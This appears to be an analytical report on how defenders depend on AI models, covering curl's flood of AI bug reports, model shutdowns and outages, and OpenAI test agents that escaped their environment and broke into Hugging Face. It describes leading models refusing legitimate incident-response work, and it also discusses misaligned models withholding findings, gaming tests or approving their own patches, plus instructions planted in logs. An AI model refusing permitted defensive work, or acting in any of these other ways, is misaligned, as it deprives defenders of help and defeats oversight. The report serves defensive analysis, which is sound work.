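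### What a report costs the person who receives it

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed verdicts on the AI reports it receives. He sells curl support, but he has no obvious stake in which scanner looks best.

In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's code and sent Stenberg the results, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. In a blog post from the same month as *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". He also said that AI tools in general are significantly better at finding security flaws than any older code analyser, and that projects that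 don't use them leave the flaws for attackers to find.

Anthropic meanwhile ran short of people to check its findings. In response, it created a free service, described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that sends projects the model's reports as soon as a scan finishes. No human reviews the reports first, so the work of checking them moves from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers of projects that join. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

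curl joined, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. As Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

This batch shows how Anthropic and its critics can both quote accurate numbers. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, close to the 94% that the outside firms confirm. The maintainers judged that only 11% described a vulnerability. curl is a hard case because people have audited its code for decades and its team recently adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A neglected project would probably get more serious findings and have fewer people to deal with them.

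Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. About ten new reports arrived every day during one week in October, according to his weekly note of 24 October 2026. He can't simply discard them. Most AI-written reports were nonsense in 2025, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that they are now typically accurate, and ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed.

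The curl team decided to handle reports of less serious flaws in public from 26 October, so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, and sees no way to avoid this.

The earlier worry about dependence was that people would stop learning skills that AI had taken over. At curl, skilled people are in greater demand than ever, and the danger is that they will burn out. Stenberg wrote in May that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours, and that he might soon have to cut them. If experienced maintainers leave, the capacity to do this work without AI shrinks, just as it would if they had forgotten how to read code.

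Money helps less than it might. In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits presumably pay for using AI models, which maintainers aren't short of. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports* that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem and that maintainers need help sorting and processing reports.

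### When the owner of the code does the fixing

People have fixed vulnerabilities much faster when they own the code they scan. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in version 148. Companies using Anthropic's tool Claude Security patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, while open-source maintainers patched 629 of Anthropic's findings in a year.

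Those companies were using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, so a better bug finder doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since a company can give its own staff the job instead of having to persuade a volunteer elsewhere. Its engineers also know how people use the software, which is much of what curl's team has to work out for each report. But Anthropic doesn't give the total number of flaws the companies found, so nobody can calculate what share they fixed or tell whether they started with the easy ones.

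Most open-source projects can't hire a security team, but whoever reports a flaw can do more of the work first. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft tried this in a pilot. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, say that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects.

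The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 describes the Microsoft and GitHub trial in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a specific fix, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws.

The pilot's 56% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 12%. According to its dashboard, Anthropic counts fixes that maintainers have released, and only 14 of the pilot's fixes had reached an official release. Counted that way, the pilot's share is 14%, close to Anthropic's, though the pilot had also had much less time. Its six projects all receive money from a GitHub security fund, so they may be better prepared than most.

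Other small efforts suggest the same approach works. Cornelißen's scanning project checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. The security company AISLE has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praises the skilled people behind the company's AI, who have also written several dozen changes to curl. All these programmes need experts to check findings, so they can grow only as fast as they can find those experts.

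### If AI writes and checks the patches

Optimists can reply that AI will soon do the checking and patching as well, and it already does some of both. The tool described in Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains how to reproduce each flaw and drafts instructions for a patch, which an engineer then works through with the model. Some of the patches Anthropic sent to curl were almost exactly right. Outside researchers also run curl's new patches through their models as soon as curl publishes them, looking for anything the team missed.

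At curl, though, automatic patches would save less time than expected. Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a vulnerability. Deciding whether a bug matters for security is the slow part, and in his October slides he describes AI as still weak at that. A maintainer of Netty, one of the projects in the GitHub pilot, said instead that fixing was the hard part. AI-written code changes can also create a new queue of proposals to review. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time, partly because Stenberg suspects that some people don't understand the changes their AI agents have written.

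Models' weaknesses in judging severity and writing patches may not last. AI bug reports went from mostly nonsense to mostly accurate in about a year, and Anthropic says models' scores on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Trust is the harder problem, because a patch is more difficult to check than a flaw. To confirm a flaw, a maintainer runs the demonstration and watches the program crash. Running it again after the patch shows only that this attack no longer works. A slightly different one might succeed, or the patch might have introduced a new flaw. The wrong report to curl was presumably an honest mistake, and the team caught it because they understood why the existing code was right. A misaligned model could make the same kind of change deliberately, with a more convincing explanation.

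If a maintainer reads and understands every patch, users still have to trust only the maintainer and the testing tools. Users also have to trust the model that wrote the patches and the model that checked them if AI does the approving too. If one company's model does both jobs, a misaligned model could approve its own work. A different company's model would be a better reviewer, but only to the extent that the two models don't tend to make the same mistakes. Developers can avoid much of this need for trust when a program is simple enough to prove correct mathematically, though little existing software comes with such a proof.

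Two tired maintainers with a backlog of 40 reports have a good reason to accept patches without reading them, and each patch that works makes the next easier to accept. Even a perfect patch has to reach the devices that need it. A television that no longer receives updates will keep its old copy of curl, however quickly AI repairs the new one.

### If the model disappears or is misaligned

Glasswing's results would hold up well if defenders lost access to the models. A patch that a maintainer released in May worked just as well in June, when Anthropic's strongest models were unavailable for almost three weeks. Maintainers also have months of reports to work through, and other companies sell scanners. Future searches depend more on continued access. Since August, more customers have been able to get what Anthropic's strongest model finds, but without direct access to the model, and they couldn't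 keep a copy running if Anthropic stopped the service. Attackers might still have their own tools, so going back to the human review of 2024 could leave defenders less safe than they were then.

Misalignment would affect the flaws a scanner reports very differently from the flaws it leaves out. If a scanner working against its makers reports a flaw, the maintainer can still run the demonstration on an isolated machine, and if the program crashes, the flaw is real. Anthropic's records include steps for reproducing each finding, so maintainers need very little trust in the model to confirm what it reports.

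But a demonstration doesn't prove that a flaw matters. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A misaligned model could exploit this by overwhelming maintainers with real but trivial bugs or steering them towards the wrong ones. Maintainers would have to confirm each bug before discovering it wasn't worth the effort.

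When a tool misses a flaw, nothing in its output shows the omission. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg posted that Mythos had found nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, had returned an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that the system produced 29 reports and that curl's team confirmed six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities within days. AISLE sells a rival product, but the evidence is good because Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand and curl's maintainers judged the new ones.

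It is less useful for ranking scanners, because Mythos had already reported flaws in earlier scans and a new system always has the advantage of different blind spots. Nothing suggests that Mythos or Codex Security withheld any findings, but if one of them had, Stenberg would have seen the same empty list. Anthropic's ledger can't rule this out, because it can show only that Anthropic hasn't changed a finding, not that the model reported everything it found.

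People can partly measure what a scanner misses, for example by running it on old code with known flaws. Threatcop, a security company, reports that Microsoft's scanner found 96% of the confirmed flaws from a five-year period in one Windows component and all of those in another. This test can reveal a poor scanner, but the flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, and a misaligned model might recognise the test and behave well. It might not even need to recognise the test, since it could skip one flaw in 25 and still score 96%.

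Another way is to compare two scanners, much as Davidson proposed comparing an AI's list of defensive projects with one from human experts. Suppose scanner A finds 40 flaws, scanner B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. B has found half of the flaws on A's list. If it has also found half of all flaws, the total is about 60. The two lists contain 50 different flaws, so about ten remain. This assumes that the scanners miss flaws independently. If there are another 40 flaws that neither scanner can detect, or that both would leave out on purpose, the estimate is still 60 but the true total is 100. Curl's experience is a reason to use scanners from different makers and to keep people who can search without them.

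In its May update, Anthropic advised organisations to use safer default settings, require more than a password to log in, and keep full logs, because these measures improve security "without depending on any single patch landing in time". They also limit what an attacker can do with a flaw that no scanner reports, including one that a model found but withheld.

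## When leading AI models were switched off

The patches from Project Glasswing kept working when the models that had found the flaws went offline, but people who use a model every day are more exposed to a shutdown. Several times since 2023, a government order or a technical fault has cut off users with little or no warning, and what happened next is some of the best evidence of how much they depended on the model.

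### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only approved Glasswing partners could use it. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone. On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

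The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The order was prompted by a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

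David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that he had declined. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) adds that a British government team had also bypassed some of the safeguards within hours of access. Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique hadn't given access to any special capability. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even its own small Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration.

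Two days after the shutdown, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and now had less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, in the middle of vital research.

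None of the people making these complaints and predictions said how many scans had stopped, how many patches came late or whether any attack succeeded as a result. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* cites Mozilla's Firefox fixes to show what defenders stood to lose, but those fixes came from the earlier Mythos Preview.

The public had used Fable 5 for only three days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, so most people could still do on 13 June what they could do on 8 June. Glasswing partners had worked with this class of model since April, and had more to lose if they had reorganised their work around it.

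Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with the executives' complaint. If weaker models could do the same job, the order protected nobody, but defenders could also switch to one and lose little. If Mythos 5 was irreplaceable, defenders lost a lot, but the government also had more reason to worry about who else might use it. Which is true probably depends on the task. Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and it also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That lead may have been shrinking. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that, as the order ended, a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests.

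The adaptation buffer gives a rough upper limit on the harm. If attackers get an equivalent model about four months after defenders do, eighteen days is about 15% of the buffer. A team that stopped work would have lost the full 15%, and one that continued with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 would have lost less.

This order covered only one company, so a contract with a second supplier would have protected users. Such a contract might not protect a London hospital from a later order if both its suppliers are American. French politicians called the shutdown a wake-up call and urged Europeans to back companies such as Mistral, a French AI developer. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, feared that customers would instead turn to Chinese suppliers, which would control their use of AI in other ways.

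Fable 5 also came back with tighter limits. Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, so some users have less access to Fable 5 than they did before it was switched off.

### Three services down on the same morning

On 3 September 2026, three of the most popular AI services failed within 90 minutes of one another. The times below are US Eastern and come from the companies' incident records, as reported in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

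| Service | Trouble began | Service restored | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | about 9:25 am | 12:16 pm | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 9:30 am | 1:07 pm | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 10:43 am | 12:55 pm | Routing error |

All three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. Some people also had problems with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge an incident. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) quotes a user who found that one Gemini model still worked. People switching from the other services might have overloaded Gemini, though nobody has shown that they did.

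Nobody has established a common cause. The Claude and Grok failures, which began within minutes of each other, may be linked. Anthropic rents a Memphis data centre from SpaceX, which had struggled to make it work for Grok, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" after the outage but didn't name them, and Anthropic hasn't said whether its own trouble was related. OpenAI's failure began more than an hour later and has a different explanation. The large cloud companies reported no major faults at the time, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, so the overlap could be a coincidence or the result of some dependency that the public status pages don't show.

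If each of the three services were down 1% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. The 93 minutes could still be bad luck, since rare overlaps do happen and people notice them more than the times when everything works. But competing brands may rent space in the same building, so a business with three suppliers can't rely on the half-minute figure unless it knows where each of them runs its models.

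Users may not know which supplier they depend on. *AI* (2026), a notice from Duke University's Office of Information Technology (OIT), warned of disruption to ChatGPT and any other application that relies on OpenAI's models. Later that morning, OIT added that Claude was having problems too.

Ticong points out that a backup supplier helps only if someone has set up the switch beforehand. She suggests that organisations rehearse by temporarily removing their main model from a task. Staff should be able to finish the task with the backup without requesting new accounts, rewriting their instructions or waiting for engineers.

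The morning's interruption is weak evidence about whether people could have managed without AI, because when a service will probably be back by lunchtime, it often makes sense to do something else until then. A longer interruption would be better evidence, especially if researchers could compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere.

### What Italy's ChatGPT ban did to programmers

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the service stayed blocked until late April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub's public activity records to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, before and after the ban. If the Italians' output changed while their neighbours' didn't, the ban was the likely reason.

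*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Output here means only the chance that a programmer released a finished version of some software on a given day, which averaged 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among people who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and their total activity on GitHub did not fall.

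Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. Over the week, use rose by about 9% for a hard-to-block entry route to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time finding a workaround and then gone back to normal.

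Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and used broader measures of output. They now found no significant overall effect on how much Italians produced, although Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks on a project's list). The daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. The later paper counts releases only as part of its broader measures, so it doesn't directly retest the 50% fall, but that figure is a poor guide to how the ban affected programmers in general.

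Surprisingly, less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after ChatGPT was switched off, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. The gain then shrank. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, though there is weak evidence that they closed fewer issues. ChatGPT may have often given wrong answers to programming questions that beginners were slow to spot, or it may have distracted them, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

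This is the best measurement available from any of these interruptions, but the interruption was mild. Programmers could still use GitHub's own AI coding tool, Copilot, as well as Claude and Google's Bard, and some kept using ChatGPT through workarounds. The second paper's data cover only four working days after the ban, and its measure of experience is the age of a person's GitHub account. Most importantly, ChatGPT was four months old, so people had had little time to forget how to work without it, and it was far weaker than the models programmers use now. A ban of the same length in 2026 could have a much larger effect, or a different one.

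### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense had used Claude for longer and built more around it. Claude was the first advanced AI model to run on the department's classified networks, where it summarised and sorted intelligence. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down. In March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Anthropic says the law usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

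In this case, the Pentagon, as the customer, saw its supplier's influence as the danger. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical tool (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic answered that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The courts have partly sided with each. In August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting of the company (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

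Predictions of how hard the replacement would be varied widely. In February, an official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work, which would complicate an abrupt switch. President Trump gave the military six months to switch, but some users thought it could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

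The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems, including the Maven intelligence platform. Google, xAI and OpenAI have taken on more of the work.

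The Pentagon had some advantages in replacing Claude. Emil Michael, who led its talks with Anthropic, said the department was already adopting other companies' models before the break, according to MeriTalk. Claude's role was also limited. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said it worked much like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Installing a new model was the easiest step. Staff also had to reconnect everything built around the old one, get security approval for the replacement and learn to use it.

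The Pentagon changed suppliers in seven months, which is quick for military software, but that doesn't show how well people worked afterwards. An analyst with a new model might work faster than before, or might spend an extra hour a day correcting its mistakes. The published accounts don't compare the quality of intelligence work before and after the switch, so they can't show how far performance fell, if at all.

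### When the problem is trust

The Pentagon's new suppliers could try to restrict its use of their models, just as Anthropic did. OpenAI signed a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public. Using several suppliers reduces this risk because the department can turn to another if one refuses a task. It offers much less protection against a model that accepts the task and quietly gives a misleading answer.

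The Pentagon also kept using Claude for months after declaring its maker, Anthropic, a security risk. This was tolerable because the dispute was mainly about what Anthropic would allow. If officials had suspected Claude of slanting its intelligence summaries, taking seven months to replace it would have been far too slow, because they would have had to either keep using suspect summaries in the meantime or accept a sudden gap in their work.

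Switching models can also make errors temporarily harder to catch. People who use a model for months learn which answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. A user who switches because of doubts about the old model therefore knows less about the new one's faults at first.

Correlated errors are another problem. When Fable 5 disappeared, the easiest substitute was Opus 4.8, from the same company. Switching to it was enough to work around a government order, but a flaw in how Anthropic trains its models might have affected Opus 4.8 too.

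Discovering that a model has been misleading its users also casts doubt on the work already done with it. For example, an office might use a model to help write 20 intelligence summaries a day. A three-hour outage would delay a few of them until the afternoon. If the office learned after six months that the model had been misleading its analysts, it would have about 2,500 suspect summaries and not know which ones were wrong. Rechecking them at an hour each would take one analyst more than a year, and some would already have influenced irreversible decisions.

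Quick substitution can also hide how much people depend on AI in general. Suppose a team produces 300 units of work with its usual model, 280 with a rival's and 100 without AI. It would lose only 20 units by switching to the rival, but 200 by giving up AI. People who lost one model in June, at the Pentagon or even in Italy could turn to another, so these cases mostly show dependence on a single supplier. A team that stopped trusting all the available models would need to know how much it depends on AI in general.

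## The Hugging Face break-in: investigating an AI with another AI

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Hugging Face asked leading AI models to help investigate, but they refused, so its staff had to decide during the emergency how far to rely on a substitute.

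### Detecting and stopping the agents

The earliest recorded actions date from 9 July, but the agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates their entry to Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, after about two and a half days.

AI helped detect the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort alerts from its security tools, and that this system connected several signals that together pointed to a break-in. But ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) says the system underrated how serious the signals were and didn't call the staff on duty, which delayed the team's response. Another summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, says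 the signals were never connected during the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face had the warning signs before anyone acted on them. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes, even at weekends.

Once people were involved, they worked out that the agents were getting in through software that processes users' datasets. They shut down the faulty part and cut network access. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company explaining that, while doing this, they also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had used as a base. The team later rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen passwords and keys.

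### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face still needed to know what the agents had read, copied or changed. The evidence covered about 17,600 actions, most of which had achieved nothing. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that reconstructing them by hand was impractical. At two minutes per action, one person would need about 590 hours, and a team of ten more than a working week.

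The team used its own AI agents, running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Much of the log was unreadable at first because the attacking agents had split their data into pieces, compressed it and encrypted it. GLM-5.2 helped the team work out how this was done and find the key, which had leaked elsewhere in the logs. Once it had decrypted the data, the team found about four times as many exposed passwords and keys as a plain search had. The team then put the attacking agents' actions in order, listed the credentials they had touched and separated real damage from noise. It also compared the attacking agents' logs with records from Hugging Face's own servers.

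Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible given the arithmetic above, but nobody did the same work by hand for comparison. The estimate also covers only the analysis of the logs. The team recovered the agents' logs while stopping the attack, so analysing them faster could do little to shorten it. To shorten it, Hugging Face needed an alert that reached somebody at the weekend. The faster analysis did help the company decide sooner which credentials to replace and whom to warn. The first public account came out three days after the agents lost access, and the detailed one, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July.

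### Why the leading models refused

The team had first sent the logs to leading models through their developers' commercial services. ZenML and noze both name Claude Opus and Fable. The providers blocked the requests because their filters, as Hugging Face put it, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". An investigator has to submit real attack commands and malicious code and ask what they do, and an attacker trying to repair a broken attack might send the same text.

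Less than two weeks earlier, Fable 5 had returned from a government-ordered withdrawal with a filter that blocked more harmless requests than the old one. The filter may be part of why Fable 5 refused, but it can't be the whole reason, because Opus refused too.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, raised a further problem in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), which is that a provider might flag a defender's account in the middle of an attack. Delangue's business is built on open models, so he benefits if people conclude that closed ones are unreliable. But his company isn't alone, as The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a similar experience with closed models.

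David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, complained more broadly that American safeguards were too strict. He said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. A month earlier, the administration he had advised had forced Fable 5 offline because people could get around its safeguards.

Sacks's argument is strongest for the work Hugging Face needed, which was explaining malicious code that had already been used. Attackers can download a model that will do this, so a refusal hardly hinders them. The argument is weaker for finding new flaws or writing new attacks, where the best closed models may still be ahead. The break-in also provides little evidence about whether safeguards on public models work, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety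 measures on hosted models.

### What GLM-5.2 solved

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. Hugging Face ran a compressed version that NVIDIA (2026) had posted on 25 June, less than three weeks before the investigation. If the attack had come in the spring, the team would have had to use an older open-weight model, which might not have been good enough.

Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, no provider could refuse a request, suspend the account or withdraw the model. This also kept the evidence private. The logs contained passwords and keys, some of which might still have worked, and sending them to another company would have risked a leak. The model also turned out to come from a different developer than the attackers did.

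None of this shows that GLM-5.2 was trustworthy. A model keeps any faults from its training wherever it runs, and GLM-5.2 was only about a month old, so outsiders had little time to look for them.

Even an honest model could be manipulated during an investigation, because it has to read text that the attacker wrote. An attacker who expected an AI investigator could hide instructions in the logs, such as to ignore certain entries. The model therefore shouldn't be able to change the systems it is examining, and people should check its conclusions before accepting them.

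### Investigating without knowing the culprit

When Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. The company thought the attackers might have used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. The team was using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate, so for all they knew, the attacker was another copy of the same model.

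The team could just as easily have used an OpenAI model if one had complied with its requests. That model would have been investigating closely related models without anyone at Hugging Face knowing. A team can't deliberately choose an investigator unrelated to the attacker until it knows who the attacker is. Until then, it could use models from several developers, although they may share some blind spots.

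OpenAI didn't know either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its own test. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. It contacted Hugging Face again and learned that two of the credentials had already been replaced because of the attack.

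Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. So Hugging Face had a clue to the culprit, but the companies made the connection only when their staff compared records.

### What people could check against the logs

People can check some of GLM-5.2's findings without trusting it. If it proposes a key for the encrypted data, an engineer can try the key with a short program, and a wrong key will produce gibberish. To check whether the agents ran a command on a certain server at a certain time, an engineer can look for matching activity in the server's records. To find out whether the agents had tampered with published software, Hugging Face compared the files' digital fingerprints with the expected ones, which requires no AI. For these checks, people need to trust only the records and a few simple tools.

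As with Project Glasswing's scanners, it is much harder to find what the model left out than to confirm what it reported. The reconstruction sorts the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups. If the model had wrongly labelled 1% of the groups harmless, a person who reread 300 groups chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. The rereading would take about 28 hours at two minutes per action. But if the model had deliberately hidden a single group, the same check would have under a 5% chance of finding it.

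Hugging Face reduced this danger by doing more than the evidence required. It replaced credentials even for systems that the agents hadn't directly accessed, and it rebuilt its compromised core systems from scratch. If GLM-5.2 had overlooked a stolen key, Hugging Face would probably have replaced it anyway. This takes extra work, but it makes safety depend less on the model's list being complete.

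Replacing the keys couldn't undo the copying of data, though, so the company had to rely on the records to work out what the agents had accessed. It concluded that they had accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat on, but it had recovered only some of their logs. OpenAI's report on the same break-in also lists four private code repositories that the agents downloaded. The two accounts don't conflict, because those repositories belonged to Hugging Face itself rather than to its customers. Still, the attacker's records are a valuable check on the victim's reconstruction, and most victims never get to see them.

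It was also hard to infer motive from the logs. Delangue told Forlini that his team had probably caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved, when in fact no human had ordered it. Hugging Face's first account mentions "decoy activity", but its later one describes thousands of failed attempts. Logs record commands and their results, so a decoy can look the same as a failed attempt. A person rereading the same entries would have had about as much trouble as the model telling them apart.

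### Keeping a model in reserve

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before they need it. Noze adds that an organisation's emergency plan should name the model to use when the usual one refuses, and that staff should test it beforehand. This preparation matters because most companies, unlike Hugging Face, don't work with open models every day or have the hardware to run them.

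A reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations could do the same. Another replied that four small AI computers would be enough. On NVIDIA's developer forum, *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster* describes a similar setup, with a trimmed version of the model that reads about 500 tokens (word fragments) per second and writes about 20. If each of the 17,600 actions were 500 tokens long, this setup could read the whole log in about five hours. Writing a 100-token note on each action would take another day. That is slow but useful if the trimmed model is good enough, though the user who built it had tried only a few prompts.

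AI companies can also make their hosted models more useful to defenders by checking who is asking. By 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. This addresses the cause of the refusals, because the company can then filter requests by whether they come from a vetted security team, not by their text alone. But a team has to join before an attack to have this access during it, and Hugging Face joined only afterwards.

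Trusted access also leaves the provider in control and requires the defender to send its evidence to another company. Here, Hugging Face would have been giving OpenAI's models the evidence against OpenAI's models. Trusted access is a good way to get stronger help in ordinary circumstances, but it doesn't replace keeping a model in reserve.

New laws could make a reserve more important. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, citing the break-in. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Such an order might stop a dangerous model, but it would also cut off defenders using that model, unless they had a copy on their own machines, which would keep running.

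### When the attackers take over the victim's AI

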